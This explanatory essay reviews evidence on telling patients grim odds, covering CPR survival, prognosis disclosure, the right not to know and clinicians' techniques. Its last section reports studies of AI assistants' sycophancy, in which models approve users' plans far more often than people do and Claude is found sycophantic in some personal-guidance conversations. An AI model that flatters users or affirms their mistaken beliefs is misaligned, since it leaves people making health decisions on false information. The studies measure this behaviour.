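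### Do people resist bad news in general?

Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan proposed in 2011 that people learn less from bad news than from good. They asked volunteers to estimate their own chance of suffering misfortunes such as a serious disease or a burglary. The volunteers then saw how often each happened to people like them and estimated again. They changed their estimates more when the true rate was lower than their first estimate than when it was higher.

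In 2016, Punit Shah and colleagues argued that this result was a product of the method. Suppose a woman who has never smoked thinks the average person's chance of getting a disease is 30% and her own is 20%. She then learns that the average is 25%. The original researchers would count this as bad news, because 25% is higher than her 20%. But the disease is rarer than she thought, so it is good news. If she still thinks she has two-thirds of the average risk, she should lower her estimate to about 17%. The original researchers would record that she heard bad news and moved the wrong way, even though her reasoning was sound.

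The method can also misclassify good news as bad, making people look too pessimistic. But Shah and colleagues used simulations to show that errors in opposite directions need not cancel out, so people with no bias could appear optimistic. They then ran five experiments and found no convincing evidence of the bias.

Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the pattern remained when they changed the analysis to address these objections. In 2022, Jason Burton and colleagues, including Shah, ran the same kind of test with events that were neither good nor bad and still found lopsided updating, which optimism couldn't have caused. We therefore shouldn't assume that people have a general resistance to bad news. Even in the 2011 experiment, people responded to bad news. An assistant has no reason to compensate by making the odds sound worse than they are.

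### What happens to the old evidence

People can also keep too much of a false belief by reasoning correctly from bad evidence. Conversations with doctors have little effect on patients' choices about CPR, which Georgiou and Georgiou attribute partly to the public's inflated expectations. The 74-year-old might count television patients along with real ones, and the more weight she gives the television patients, the more of her error she keeps.

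Suppose a viewer has seen 40 of 60 television patients go home, and then learns that 15 of 100 real patients did. If she weights all the cases equally, her estimate is 55 survivors out of 160, or 34%. If she decides that a television case counts a tenth as much as a real one, the 60 cases shrink to 6 and the 40 survivors to 4, and her estimate becomes 19 survivors out of 106, or 18%.

She would need to hear about 1,000 real patients, 150 of whom survived, to reach 18% while still giving television full weight. Giving her a good reason to discount television therefore moves her estimate as much as telling her about ten times as many real patients.

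The same arithmetic works in reverse for someone who thinks the figure doesn't apply to her. If she gives television full weight and counts each real patient as a tenth because "they weren't like me", she has 41.5 survivors out of 70, or 59%. She has listened to the doctor, but her estimate has fallen by only eight points, from 67%.

This is a model of reasoning, not a finding about how people think. Few viewers could say how many resuscitations they have seen. If people pooled cases this way, the 140,144 patients in the American registry would far outweigh any number they had seen on television. Someone who hears the registry's figure and still expects most patients to survive may be treating the figure as one more opinion. The model also doesn't account for a relative who says 90% out of loyalty.

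We also don't know how much an explanation would make people discount what they have seen on television, since warnings did not stop the story readers in Marsh and Fazio's experiment from absorbing errors. Researchers could test this by telling one group only that 15 in 100 patients survive, and telling another group the same figure and that television patients do much better because scriptwriters choose who lives.

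## Does hearing grim odds do harm, and what of those who would rather not know?

A user who overestimates how often CPR works may be happier for it, and correcting her could frighten her and take away her hope. Doctors have long had the same worry. When Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about 90% preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. In the late 1970s, Dennis Novack and colleagues put the same questions to American hospital doctors, and 97% preferred to tell patients.

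Doctors are still more guarded about the odds than about the diagnosis. *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma* (2026) cites a study in which doctors said they would give a frank estimate of survival only 37% of the time, even to cancer patients who asked for one. Etkind, Weetman and colleagues reviewed 205 papers for *Improving communication of prognostic uncertainty in advanced illness* (2026). They say doctors avoid the subject mainly because they fear taking away hope or don't know what will happen.

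### Patients who are told

Wright, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Associations between end-of-life discussions, patient mental health, medical care near death*, followed 332 Americans with advanced cancer until they died. About 37% said they had talked with a doctor about the end of life. According to *End of life discussions with physicians have benefits*, an article for clinicians about the study, these patients were not significantly more distressed or more likely to have a psychiatric disorder than the others.

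Andrea Enzinger and colleagues had a similar result in 2015 with 590 patients whose cancer had spread and grown despite chemotherapy. *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care* reports that patients who recalled a doctor's estimate of their life expectancy were no sadder or more worried than those who didn't. But the margin of error for major depression ran from slightly lower odds among patients who recalled an estimate to about four times the odds, so the study can't rule out serious harm to some of them.

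Both studies were observational, so doctors' choice of whom to speak to frankly could have skewed the results. Doctors may have been franker with patients who seemed calm, which would make frankness look harmless, or with the sickest patients, which would make it look worse than it is.

Surveys taken at a single point in time are even harder to interpret. *Dimensions of spiritual well-being in relation to physical and psychological symptoms* reports that, among 108 cancer patients in a palliative care unit, those who knew their diagnosis were more anxious and depressed. *Cancer patients' awareness of extent of disease* reports less anxiety and depression in patients who knew their prognosis, but only five patients did, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics.

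Researchers can't ethically choose at random which patients learn that they are dying, so they show people videos of acted consultations instead. The cancer review covers two experiments in which healthy women watched a doctor tell a patient that her cancer was incurable. The women's skin or heart activity showed signs of stress as they heard the news. Two other experiments compared videos with and without survival figures, and the figures did not make viewers more anxious on average. In one of these, unexpectedly, women who habitually seek out detailed information became more anxious after hearing the figures than women who don't.

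Bad news about oneself is much harder to hear than bad news given to an actor. *Potential Adverse Outcomes of Shared Decision Making about Palliative Cancer Treatment* (van de Water, Bos–van den Hoek and colleagues, 2023) used recordings of Dutch consultations with 194 people who had incurable cancer. It found that patients felt more tense and helpless a week later if the oncologist had explained the options thoroughly. It found no such link after three months, but by then only 126 patients were providing data, and those who had died or dropped out may have been doing worse.

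The explanations may not have caused the distress, because oncologists may explain more to patients who already seem troubled. The researchers had randomly assigned some oncologists to training that greatly increased shared decision-making, and those oncologists' patients felt no worse than other patients.

The best evidence on CPR itself comes from the Swiss trial of code status discussions. Becker and colleagues measured fear and disturbance with a single question each and found similar levels in both groups. Most of those patients were considering an emergency that might never happen. The 74-year-old with the advance directive is in much the same position, so their reactions are probably a better guide to hers than the reactions of people who have just learned they are dying.

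### Families in intensive care

The most worrying result comes from a trial by Carson and colleagues (2016), who enrolled 365 relatives of 256 patients who had been on a ventilator for at least a week in four American intensive care units. They randomly assigned about half the families to meetings with palliative care specialists, who discussed the prognosis and offered emotional support. The other families had only the usual meetings with intensive care staff. Both groups received a brochure.

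Three months later, the extra meetings had not reduced anxiety or depression. Relatives in that group averaged 12.2 on a 42-point scale of these symptoms, compared with 11.4 in the other group. They also scored higher for post-traumatic symptoms, averaging 25.9 out of 88 compared with 21.3.

The difference in post-traumatic symptoms was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers also adjusted for the hospital and for relatives' race and sex. The trial also didn't compare candour with silence, because families in both groups had about two meetings with the intensive care staff. Many of those in the extra meetings had probably heard the prognosis before. Carson and colleagues suggest that focusing further on prognosis may upset families who already have enough information, without helping them.

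An earlier French trial had the opposite result. Lautrette and colleagues (2007) offered a planned conference and a brochure to the families of patients whom doctors expected to die within days. *Guiding intensive care physicians' communication and behavior towards bereaved relatives* reports that 45% of these relatives had post-traumatic symptoms three months after the death, compared with 69% in the comparison group.

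Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients*, pooled 15 intensive care trials, including both of these. On average, the programmes had no significant effect on relatives' depression, anxiety or post-traumatic symptoms. But the results for post-traumatic symptoms varied so much that some programmes could be helping and others harming.

The two trials differed in ways that could explain their results. The French families knew that death was close, while many American families were still waiting to see whether the patient would recover. In the American trial, intensive care doctors attended fewer than one in ten of the extra meetings, so relatives may have heard conflicting accounts.

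A daughter whose father has been on a ventilator for ten days has probably heard his prognosis already. If she asks an assistant how the ventilator works, volunteering his odds of survival could hurt her without telling her anything new.

### Hope and trust

Hope seems to survive bad odds better than many doctors fear. *Hope and meaning-making in phase 1 oncology trials* (2022) reviews interviews with people who had joined early trials of cancer drugs. Most accepted that the trial was not expected to treat their disease, but they hoped it would anyway, much as someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win without expecting to. (People who volunteer for such trials may be unusually good at this.)

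Survival figures don't affect everyone's hope in the same way. In a study described in the cancer review, Hagerty and colleagues (2005) asked 126 Australians with incurable cancer what a doctor could do to give them hope. Of these patients, 30% found statistics about life expectancy hopeful, 32% did not, and the rest were neutral. They agreed much more about evasiveness, with 91% saying that a doctor who seemed nervous or uncomfortable gave them no hope, and 82% saying the same of euphemisms.

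Candour doesn't seem to damage patients' relationships with their doctors. Fenton and colleagues (2018) recorded the consultations of 265 people with advanced cancer. On one measure, patients whose doctors talked more about prognosis felt a stronger bond with them three months later. A second measure showed no difference. But these patients knew their doctors and expected to see them again, so we can't assume they would have reacted the same way to software.

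Etkind and colleagues found little evidence that discussing an uncertain prognosis reduces hope, as long as the patient wants the discussion.

### How many people want to know?

Most patients want to know. Jenkins, Fallowfield and Saul surveyed 2,331 British cancer patients in 2001, and 87% wanted all possible information, good or bad. Fewer people want to hear how long they are likely to live. In Enzinger and colleagues' study, 71% wanted to know this, though only about 18% recalled a doctor telling them. Van de Water and colleagues note that up to 30% of patients with advanced cancer don't want to know their life expectancy. Elkin and colleagues (2007) interviewed 73 patients in their seventies and eighties with advanced bowel cancer, and only 44% wanted information about survival when they chose a treatment.

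According to Etkind and colleagues, a few studies suggest that patients are less likely to want a prognosis if they are older, less educated, more anxious or closer to death. People can also change their minds during an illness.

Views on disclosure also differ between cultures, but a person's culture is a poor guide to what that person wants. Leslie Blackhall and colleagues (1995) surveyed 800 people aged 65 or over in Los Angeles, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. They asked whether doctors should tell a patient that an illness is terminal. The share who said yes was 69% among European Americans, 63% among African Americans, 48% among Mexican Americans and 35% among Korean Americans. A doctor who told every European American and no Korean American would have gone against the views of about a third of both groups. The survey is three decades old, and it asked about patients in general,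 so some respondents may have wanted something different for themselves.

Etkind and colleagues report that doctors and relatives often guess these wishes wrongly. A wrong guess may do harm. *Economic Burden and Quality of Life of Hepatocellular Carcinoma in Greater China* describes a study of 218 hospital patients in Chongqing. Those whose wishes about disclosure had been met left hospital in a better emotional state than those whose wishes had not. The study was observational, and patients who feel well may be more inclined to say that they got what they wanted.

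Waiting for patients to ask doesn't work well either. Etkind and colleagues describe doctors and patients each waiting for the other to raise the subject, so the conversation may never happen. Asking people what they want to know is more reliable.

### Is there a right not to know?

Some people, if asked, will say they don't want the figures, and many ethicists and lawmakers think others should respect this. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine entitles people to information about their health, but also says others should respect their wish not to receive it.

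Roberto Andorno defended a right not to know in 2004 on the grounds that autonomy, a person's control over her own life, includes deciding what to know about her future. Most people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disorder, decline the genetic test that would tell them whether they will develop it. They understand what the test would reveal and prefer not to know. Andorno adds that a person has to express this wish, because others should not presume it.

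David Ost argued in 1984 that patients have no right not to know. In his view, people have rights over their own treatment because they can make rational choices, and someone who refuses relevant information gives up what they need to make one. He concluded that patients have both a right and a duty to be informed. John Harris and Kirsty Keywood argued in 2001 that a person who lacks information relevant to an important choice is not fully governing herself when she makes it, even if she chose to be ignorant.

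The duty Ost proposes seems too strong, because nobody learns everything relevant to a decision. A patient can sensibly agree to surgery without hearing how often each anaesthetic drug causes nausea. But Harris and Keywood are right that ignorance has a downside when the missing fact could change the choice.

A patient can avoid much of that harm by letting someone else decide. If the 74-year-old tells her doctor, "I don't want the odds, talk to my daughter", the decision can still be made by someone who knows them. The daughter has less right to refuse to hear the odds, since she is deciding about her mother's life. If she can't bear to hear them, it may be better for another relative to decide.

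In "Offering Truth" (1993), the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman discussed families who ask doctors to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. He thought the doctor should find out what the patient already understands, ask how much more she wants to know, and follow her answer, whether she wants every detail or prefers to leave the matter to her family. That way, the doctor neither agrees to hide the diagnosis nor forces the facts on her.

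Offering to tell people their odds can hint at what the odds are. A patient who hears "How much would you like to know?" just after a scan will probably suspect bad news. Doctors can reduce this risk by asking every patient early on, before there is any news. An assistant could offer survival figures to everyone who asks for help with a CPR request, so that the offer implies nothing about a particular user's health.

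### When a doctor may stay silent

Freedman's approach lets the patient decide whether to hear the truth. Under the doctrine of therapeutic privilege, the doctor decides for her and may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm her. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), an American appeals court accepted this privilege in cases such as when a patient would become too distraught to make a rational decision. It also warned that doctors may not keep quiet about a risk simply because the patient might then refuse treatment they think she needs.

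The UK Supreme Court applied a similar limit in 2015. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, had a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention it, believing that most women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. The court ruled that the obstetrician should have told her. It said doctors may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm a patient's health, but may not use this exception to prevent a choice they consider unwise.

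Another British case concerned a do-not-resuscitate order. Doctors in Cambridge put one in the notes of Janet Tracey, who had terminal lung cancer, without consulting her. In 2014 the Court of Appeal ruled that doctors must normally involve the patient in this decision unless they think doing so would cause her physical or psychological harm, and that likely distress alone does not justify leaving her out.

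Under the American Medical Association's ethical code, it is unacceptable to withhold information from patients without their knowledge or consent, except in emergencies.

Doctors still often stay silent. When researchers interviewed 258 doctors at the University Hospital of Basel in 2018, 72% recalled deciding on a DNR order without first discussing it with the patient. These doctors were more likely than the others to report conflicts with patients and relatives over code status (62% versus 39%).

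An assistant that leaves out survival figures because a user sounds anxious is doing what these rules forbid, and it has much less information about her than a doctor would have. The exception could apply to a user who says she is thinking of killing herself, because a grim figure could add to a serious danger and the form can wait.

### Declining a number, or deciding on a false one

Suppose the 74-year-old says, "I know CPR often fails. I don't want the statistics, but I want them to try." She has declined the figure knowing roughly what she is missing. If she would want CPR even with a very low chance of success, the exact figure wouldn't change her choice. An assistant can help her without telling her the figure.

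She said that CPR usually brings people back. She hasn't declined to hear the real odds, because she thinks she already knows them. An assistant that keeps quiet therefore can't claim to be respecting a wish not to know, and she may be making her decision based on a false belief.

This case is harder because nobody can ask whether she wants the correction without giving her some of it. If the assistant asks the neutral question "Would you like to know how often CPR works?", she may say no because she thinks she already knows. If it says, "CPR works much less often than most people think. Would you like the figures?", it has already told her that she is probably wrong.

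The second question is better. It gives her enough information to make an informed choice about the rest, and the Swiss results suggest that most people in her position can hear such news without much distress. Her daughter and doctors may also have to rely on what she writes. The argument would be weaker for a dying man who says he expects to be home by spring and has no decisions left to make, because correcting him could cause pain without improving any choice.

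A user might hear that CPR usually fails, decline to hear the figures, and then ask the assistant to write that she wants CPR because it usually works. Her right not to know lets her decline the figures, but it doesn't require anyone else to confirm something false. The assistant can record her wish for CPR without including the false claim.

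## How do skilled clinicians say it?

Many doctors ask patients whether they want CPR without telling them how often it works. For *‘It's not magic’* (2021), Sterie, Jones and colleagues recorded 43 conversations about CPR between doctors and newly admitted patients at a Swiss geriatric rehabilitation hospital. The patients were 84 on average, and the talk about CPR typically took less than two minutes. The doctors explained what CPR involves in 23 conversations but mentioned its risks or results in only 10.

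Patients who sounded sure gave doctors little reason to explain anything. When one doctor asked a patient about resuscitation, the patient replied, "Oh yes of course," and the doctor said, "All right." The 74-year-old who thinks CPR usually brings people back might well have had the same conversation. Sterie and colleagues argue that doctors should find out what even confident patients understand, because so much false information about CPR circulates.

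A doctor's question can also reinforce the false belief. Park (2025), in *From code status to core values*, describes asking every patient about "pumping on your chest to bring you back to life". A patient could reasonably assume from this that the pumping works. A 2015 commentary, *Rituals in Death and Dying*, criticises doctors who ask relatives whether to try restarting a parent's heart or "just" let the parent die. But the wording it calls more accurate mentions pounding on a frail woman's chest and breaking her ribs, which could sway relatives just as strongly against resuscitation.

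### Ask, tell, ask

People who teach doctors to communicate often recommend a method called ask-tell-ask. The doctor finds out what the patient believes and wants to know, gives one piece of information, and then checks what the patient heard.

With the 74-year-old, a doctor might begin, "What have you heard about how people do after CPR?" If she says that it usually works, the doctor could tell her that it works less often than that and ask if she would like to hear the figures. If she says yes, the doctor might continue, "Of every 100 people who have a cardiac arrest in an American hospital, about 24 live to go home and 76 die." The doctor then stops talking, gives her time to react, and asks, "I'd like to check that I explained that clearly. How would you put it to your daughter?"

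The last question can reveal errors that a nod would hide. If she answers, "There's a one in four chance that my heart will stop", she has remembered the number but attached it to the wrong event. She might also repeat the figure correctly without believing it, like many of the relatives in the web tool trial. To find out whether she believes it, a doctor has to ask separately, for example, "Does that sound right to you?"

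The method as a whole rests mainly on expert opinion. The cancer specialist Anthony Back and colleagues recommended it in 2005 from their experience as clinicians and teachers. Its last step, called teach-back, has better support. Reviewers have generally found that patients remember more if they explain the information back to the clinician, although many of the studies were small and few involved grim odds.

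The advice to pause after giving the figure also comes from experts' experience. *Discussing Prognosis and Shared Decision-Making* (Sommovilla, Kopecky and Campbell, 2019) says surgeons must respond to a patient's emotion after bad news before they discuss treatment. If the woman looked shaken, the doctor might say, "That's lower than you expected", and wait.

### Words or numbers

A doctor who wants to be gentle may say that survival is "unlikely". One patient might take this to mean 5% and another 30%, because people interpret the word in light of what they already expected. European rules for medicine leaflets define a "common" side effect as one that affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people, but in experiments, readers have usually taken the word to mean a much higher risk.

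Some clinicians still prefer words to numbers. *Communicating health risk in chronic kidney disease*, a research review, describes a study in which clinicians told patients that their risk of needing dialysis was "high, medium or low". The clinicians liked having less information to get across, but the researchers did not find out whether patients preferred these categories.

People can reinterpret numbers too, as the surrogates did when they read a 5% chance of survival as 15%, but a doctor can detect this more easily than with words. If the woman hears "24 in 100" and later says "about half", the doctor knows something has gone wrong. But when she repeats the word "unlikely", she and the doctor may have very different chances in mind without either of them noticing.

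Numbers are easier to compare if they share a denominator. In 1997 the psychologist Kimihiko Yamagishi found that people rated a cancer as riskier when told that it kills 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when told that it kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high. They apparently gave too little weight to the size of the group. Some people similarly think "1 in 10" is a larger chance than "1 in 4" because 10 is the larger number. A doctor can avoid this by saying "10 in 100" and "25 in 100" instead.

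Naming the group that a number describes also helps. "You have a 24% chance" sounds like a fact about this patient, while "24 of every 100 people who have a cardiac arrest in hospital" makes clear who was counted. In a 2011 Cochrane review, Elie Akl and colleagues found that people understood frequencies better than percentages. Most of that evidence came from questions about screening and diagnostic tests, which require people to combine several numbers, so the advantage may be smaller for a single number, such as the chance of surviving CPR.

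### Pictures of the odds

An icon array shows the same frequency visually. A typical one has 100 figures, with 24 in one colour for the people who survived and 76 in another for those who died. The viewer sees both groups at once without doing any arithmetic.

An experiment by Angela Fagerlin, Catharine Wang and Peter Ubel (2005) suggests that these pictures could be especially useful to people who have learned the odds from stories. They asked people to imagine having heart disease and to choose between two treatments. Everyone received the same success rates and read accounts from former patients, but the mix of good and bad accounts differed between groups. The mix influenced the choices of people who saw the rates only as numbers. An icon array greatly reduced this influence.

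The participants weren't really ill, and a few short testimonials influence people much less than years of hospital drama. Still, the experiment tested almost exactly the problem people face when fiction has shaped their expectations, which is weighing vivid cases against the rate at which an outcome occurs.

### Saying both halves

"24 in 100 survive" and "76 in 100 die" contain the same information, but people may react to them differently. In a 1982 experiment, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, doctors and graduate students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered better long-term survival, but some patients died during or soon after the operation. People, including the doctors, chose radiation considerably more often when they read how many patients had died than when they read how many had lived.

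In 2011, Akl and colleagues reviewed experiments on the framing of health messages and found that positive wording tended to make a treatment seem more effective but made little or no consistent difference to what people did. We therefore can't predict how much the wording would affect a decision about CPR. Giving both the positive and negative wording adds only a few words, and the doctor then doesn't have to choose a frame for the patient.

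Numerical formats have the most direct evidence of improving understanding. That evidence includes the Cochrane review of decision aids, many of which use these formats. For CPR, the evidence comes from whole programmes. In their 2019 review, Becker and colleagues found that patients knew more about resuscitation after a video or other extra information in the five trials that measured knowledge, but we can't tell from this how much the format of the numbers contributed.

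### Explaining where the belief came from

The title of Sterie and colleagues' study comes from a doctor who asked a patient what he would want if his heart stopped. The patient didn't answer, so the doctor explained that resuscitation "is not magic", that it takes more than pressing a button, and that the chances of success are very low.

This doctor at least mentioned the odds, which most of the others didn't. But Sterie and colleagues think the remark was ironic and made CPR sound undesirable. The doctor also never explained why the chances were so low. A patient who believed that CPR nearly always works might think the doctor found that belief foolish and keep it to herself, and the doctor would then lose the chance to correct it.

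It is more respectful to treat the belief as a sensible conclusion from unusual cases. If a patient says she has seen CPR work on television, a doctor might reply, "It often does work there. The writers choose who lives, and most of their patients are young. The people we treat are usually older and already ill, and most of them die." This gives her a reason to discount the television cases without suggesting she was gullible.

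A belief that comes from a true story needs a different reply. If a patient's neighbour survived resuscitation, her doctor might say, "I'm glad he recovered, and it does happen. Of every 100 people whom ambulance crews try to resuscitate, about 10 go home." This lets her keep what she knows about her neighbour and change only her idea of how typical he was.

Nobody seems to have tested these replies with CPR patients, but laboratory research supports offering an explanation. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read about a warehouse fire and a cupboard of flammable materials, then learned that the cupboard had been empty. Many still blamed the materials for the fire, but they did so less often if the report also gave another cause. By analogy, explaining why a patient had seen so many people survive CPR may correct the patient's belief better than saying "that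 isn't true."

Some hospitals have tried to correct patients' overconfidence in CPR without discussing its source. *CODE* (Petersen, Tulsky and Mendu) explains that these hospitals have replaced "do not resuscitate" with "do not *attempt* resuscitation" to make clear that CPR often fails. The change is sensible, but *CODE* offers it as expert advice, and the new wording doesn't show patients how often CPR succeeds.

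### A range of survival times

A patient with advanced cancer may ask how long she has to live. "About twelve months" sounds like a date, but it is only a median. The oncologists Belinda Kiely and Martin Stockler and their colleagues suggest describing a worst case, a typical range and a best case.

A doctor can estimate all of these from the median. Suppose patients die at a constant rate and the median survival is m months. The share still alive after t months is then 2^(−t/m), which gives the following times:

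| Share of patients who have died | Time as a multiple of the median | If the median is 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | about 2 months |
| 25% | 0.42 | about 5 months |
| 50% | 1 | 12 months |
| 75% | 2 | 24 months |
| 90% | 3.3 | about 40 months |

The doctor could say: "If I think of 100 people in your position, about ten would die within two months. Half would live between five months and two years, and about ten would live more than three years." Death rates are rarely constant, but Kiely and colleagues found that similar multiples of the median survival time fitted the results of many advanced cancer trials reasonably well.

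This range includes both the patients who die early and the long tail of survivors that gave Stephen Jay Gould grounds for hope. In surveys, people who have had cancer have generally preferred it to a median alone, but this doesn't establish that they understand the range better. The method also doesn't suit yes-or-no outcomes such as survival to discharge.

### Best case, worst case

Surgeons use a similar method, called best case/worst case, to compare treatments. They draw a simple diagram of two options and tell a short story about the best, worst and most likely outcome of each. The American College of Surgeons recommends the method partly because it avoids "bombarding patients with statistics".

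A surgeon might tell a frail man with a torn bowel, "If we operate, the best I can imagine is several weeks in hospital and then a nursing home. In the worst case, you would die in intensive care on a ventilator. I think you would most likely survive the operation but never be well enough to live at home." The surgeon would then describe what would happen without an operation. The man may care more about living at home than about just surviving, and these descriptions cover both.

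The evidence from surgery is limited. NEJM Journal Watch describes a pilot study by Taylor and colleagues (2017), who analysed surgeons' conversations with 12 older patients before training in the method and with another 20 afterwards. The median score for shared decision-making rose from 41% to 74%. The reviewer thought the study was far too small to give reliable numbers. The score also measured how the conversations went, so it can't show whether patients understood their prospects better.

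*Best Case/Worst Case Communication Tool for Trauma Intensive Care Units* (Fritz, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) studied an adapted version of the tool at eight American trauma centres. Each day, the team leader described the best and worst outcomes that were still plausible, and a colleague recorded them on a chart near the patient's room. Staff then used the chart to tell the family, "Here's what we are hoping for" and "Here's what we are worried about".

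The method took one or two minutes per patient and reached an estimated 1,354 of 1,849 eligible patients. Clinicians said that families who watched the best case get worse over several days were less shocked when they had to make a hard decision. But this evidence comes from interviews with 48 clinicians and reflects their impressions of what families understood.

Some clinicians also worried that families would treat the best case as a promise. This is a real risk with someone who is already too optimistic, because a description of the best case doesn't include its probability. A woman who thinks CPR works 75% of the time could hear a best case in which she goes home and take it as confirmation, so she would also need to know how often that case happens.

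Better evidence may come from two randomised trials run by the University of Wisconsin. *A Randomized Clinical Trial of Scenario Planning for Older Adults*, with 7,600 participants, was still active in May 2026. *A Communication Tool to Assist Older Adults Facing Dialysis Choices*, with 407 participants, has finished.

### Hoping and preparing

The two phrases on the trauma wards resemble advice that Anthony Back, Robert Arnold and Timothy Quill gave doctors in 2003, to hope for the best and prepare for the worst. A doctor might tell a patient's son, "I hope he gets through this too. I'd also like us to talk about what he would want if he doesn't."

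This approach suits relatives who feel they owe the patient their optimism. The son doesn't have to lower his hopes, or even agree on a probability, before he helps to plan. But the doctor would still have to tell him the odds, because if he thinks the worst has a 5% chance of happening when the real figure is 80%, he may prepare for it about as seriously as he prepares for a house fire.

Back and his colleagues based their advice on clinical experience. Masanori Mori and colleagues later asked Japanese women who had been treated for breast cancer to rate different ways of giving a prognosis. They reported in 2019 that the women tended to prefer versions that gave a wider range of survival times and added a statement about hoping and preparing. These ratings are evidence of which words people like to hear, but we don't know whether the words leave them better informed.

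### The Serious Illness Conversation Guide

Ariadne Labs, a health research centre in Boston, combined several of these techniques in its Serious Illness ConversationGuide. The clinician asks permission to talk about the future, then asks what the patient understands and how much she wants to know. To share the prognosis, the clinician might say, "I hope you'll have a long time, but I'm worried that it could be as short as a few months." The clinician then asks about the patient's goals, fears and sources of strength, and records the conversation where other staff can find it.

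*‘It's given us the opportunity’* describes how staff at two British hospital sites sent patients an information sheet before the conversation and let them decline to have the conversation. This gives patients some control over whether they hear a prognosis.

*The Serious Illness Care Program in Oncology* (Karim, Levine and Simon, 2022) summarises the programme's main trial, which enrolled 91 clinicians and 278 patients with advanced cancer. The programme made no difference to whether patients received care that matched their goals or felt at peace near the end of life, the trial's two main outcomes, but the researchers could assess these in only 64 patients. After 14 weeks, 5% of patients in the programme had moderate to severe anxiety, compared with 10% of the others, and 11% had symptoms of depression, compared with 21%.

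The guide also led clinicians to have these conversations earlier. Among patients who died, the first recorded conversation took place a median of 143 days before death in the programme group and 71 days in the comparison group. But a study of 25 of the conversations found that, even with the guide, clinicians struggled to give a prognosis and respond to patients' emotions.

Trials in other settings have had similar results. *Serious Illness Conversations in the Emergency Department for Older Adults* (Ouchi, Block and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 141 patients to usual care or to a conversation of about 15 minutes with a trained nurse. A month later, the groups were equally ready to discuss their wishes with a doctor. After six months, doctors had recorded the wishes of 31% of patients who had talked with the nurse, compared with 13% of the others.

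In *Advance Care Planning, End-of-Life Preferences, and Burdensome Care*, a trial of a different programme in primary care, clinicians recorded the wishes of more patients, but patients also received more potentially burdensome treatment at the end of life. By contrast, Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reports that a short video and a structured conversation in its own emergency department trial led to care that clinicians rated as better matched to patients' wishes. None of these results shows whether patients understood their odds more accurately.

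### Odds first or values first?

*Patient Preferences for Code Status Discussions* (Joshi, Malik and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of discussing CPR with 46 seriously ill patients who had recently left a Boston hospital. Patients randomly assigned to the information-centred conversation heard how likely they were to recover after CPR. In the values-centred conversation, the clinician asked what mattered to the patient and used the answers to recommend for or against CPR.

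Patients felt more "heard and understood" in the values-centred conversation. Liu, who summarised the trial for the medical digest JournalFeed, reports that 63% felt completely heard, compared with 32% in the information-centred conversation. Most patients (89%) said they definitely or probably wanted to hear their own doctor's recommendation.

Liu also reports that 86% of patients in the values-centred group chose full code, compared with 55% of those who heard the odds. In a trial this small, the gap amounts to about seven people. The clinicians' recommendations may have caused the gap, or the patients who didn't hear the odds may have kept overestimating them. If the second explanation is right, some patients felt completely heard but based their choice on a false belief. A doctor could probably also make a patient feel heard by agreeing that CPR usually works.

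Other patients have been less keen on the values-centred approach. *Seriously ill hospitalized patients' perspectives on the benefits and harms* describes interviews with 20 hospital patients who watched videos of both kinds of conversation. Seven preferred the information-focused video, three the values-based one, and half had no preference. Only 40% would have felt comfortable with a doctor's recommendation about CPR. According to a draft of the paper, titled *Expert Recommendations in CPR Discussions*, some patients found questions about their goals too intimate coming from a doctor they had just met, while others said that bleak and certain information might make them distrust the doctor.

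These patients were judging an actor's conversation with someone else, while the Boston patients had just had a conversation themselves and were thinking of their own doctor. Both studies are too small to settle whether most people want a recommendation. A recommendation may also make little difference. In a trial that Becker and colleagues describe in their 2019 review, patients made similar choices about CPR whether the doctor ended with a question or recommended a DNR order, and they found the doctor equally compassionate either way.

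A doctor can ask about values and still give the odds, as the Swiss doctors who used the CLEAR checklist did. The patient's answers also help the doctor choose which figure to give. If the 74-year-old says she wants every chance to see her grandson graduate, the doctor could reasonably start with the chance of surviving to discharge. If she says she couldn't bear to lose her memory, she needs to hear how many people go home with good brain function.

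## What do AI assistants do now when a user's hopes are unrealistic?

A doctor who asks the 74-year-old what she has heard about CPR has a chance to correct her. If she takes her advance directive to an AI assistant instead, it may write the sentence she asked for without correcting her. Researchers have run many tests of how assistants respond to mistaken users, but most concern personal conflicts, drugs or symptoms, so they are only indirect evidence of how an assistant would respond to her.

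### How often assistants agree

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a total of 11,587 messages about personal matters. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The researchers report that the models approved of what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

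The figure of 49% more approval from models than from people is probably an average of three gaps in percentage points, not a relative increase. On ordinary requests for advice, people approved in 39% of cases and the models' rate was 48 points higher. The models approved in 51% of cases on posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and in 47% on descriptions of harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. These three numbers average 49. A relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, because the human rate there was zero by design.

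If this reading is right, the models approved about 87% of the time on ordinary requests. However, Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. For a typical model, that was 885 of the 3,027 replies to these requests. The other replies may have given a balanced view or avoided the question.

The rate looks much lower in everyday use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers 37,657 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

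Health and wellness was the most common topic, at 27% of conversations. Anthropic names only relationships and spirituality as exceptions to the low overall rate. The published shares imply an average rate of about 7% outside relationships, and the rate for health was probably close to that.

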